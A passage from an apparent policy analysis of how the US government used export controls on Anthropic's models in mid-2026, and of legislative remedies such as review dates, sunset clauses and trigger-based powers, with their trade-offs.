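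Other lawyers had read the June order differently. An article in Just Security, written before the withdrawal, argued that the president could not create a licensing system without statutory support, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. An analysis in Lawfare called the testing provision in a May draft of the order "conspicuously hands-off". They were right about the text, but the Commerce Department relied on export-control law instead, and Anthropic complied and negotiated. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, so courts had little time to intervene.

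Defenders can also argue that a temporary response to a security concern is not a licence, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. On balance, "licensing in practice" fairly describes the situation for the most capable models in the summer of 2026, because their developers had good reason to think they needed approval. It would be misleading for AI models in general.

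The events support the fear of escalation in one respect. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who control a company's access to revenue can extract concessions from it, and Anthropic made several promises before its models returned. But the officials used powers they already had, and blocking a modest law would not have removed them.

RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that a system without clear rules could also slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. OpenAI cooperated but didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

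### Remedies and their costs

Legislators can make a rule easier to change in several ways. Because Congress passes so few laws, it helps to consider what happens to the rule if Congress takes no further action.

| Remedy | If the legislature does nothing | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated definition | An agency can still update the rule | Unelected officials decide whom the law covers |
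| Review date | The old rule stays in force | Legislators can ignore the findings |
| Sunset clause (an expiry date) | The rule lapses | A useful rule may disappear |
| Power with a trigger | Officials can act only if the condition is met | Someone must judge ambiguous evidence |

Letting an agency update a definition is the quickest way to keep it current, but Winter and Bullock note that recent Supreme Court decisions limit how much authority Congress can delegate. Skipping public consultation would save more time, but the agency would hear from fewer of the people affected. Secrecy can also leave developers unsure whether the government will review their models, so Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep their most sensitive tests classified but publish a threshold for computing power or capability.

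A review date places little burden on the legislature and commits it to little. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but only legislators can adopt them. Reviews can still be useful. A review of London's flood plan brought the decision on the Thames Barrier forward by ten years.

The effect of a sunset clause depends on what it ends. If Congress does nothing, the expiry of a safety duty leaves companies with fewer obligations, while the expiry of preemption returns power to the states. The House draft's three-year limit therefore preserves more choice than the ten-year moratorium would have, although models may change greatly before it ends. An expiry date also does not guarantee that a power will end. Congress set expiry dates for many of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, then made most of those powers permanent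 in 2006.

A power that officials can use only when a defined condition is met would respond most directly to the events of June. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would make any restriction temporary and require public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule it. These safeguards would slow officials down in a real emergency, though courts could review a short suspension after it began. The center also wants the safeguards to apply whichever law the government uses, so that officials couldn't avoid them by using export controls again.
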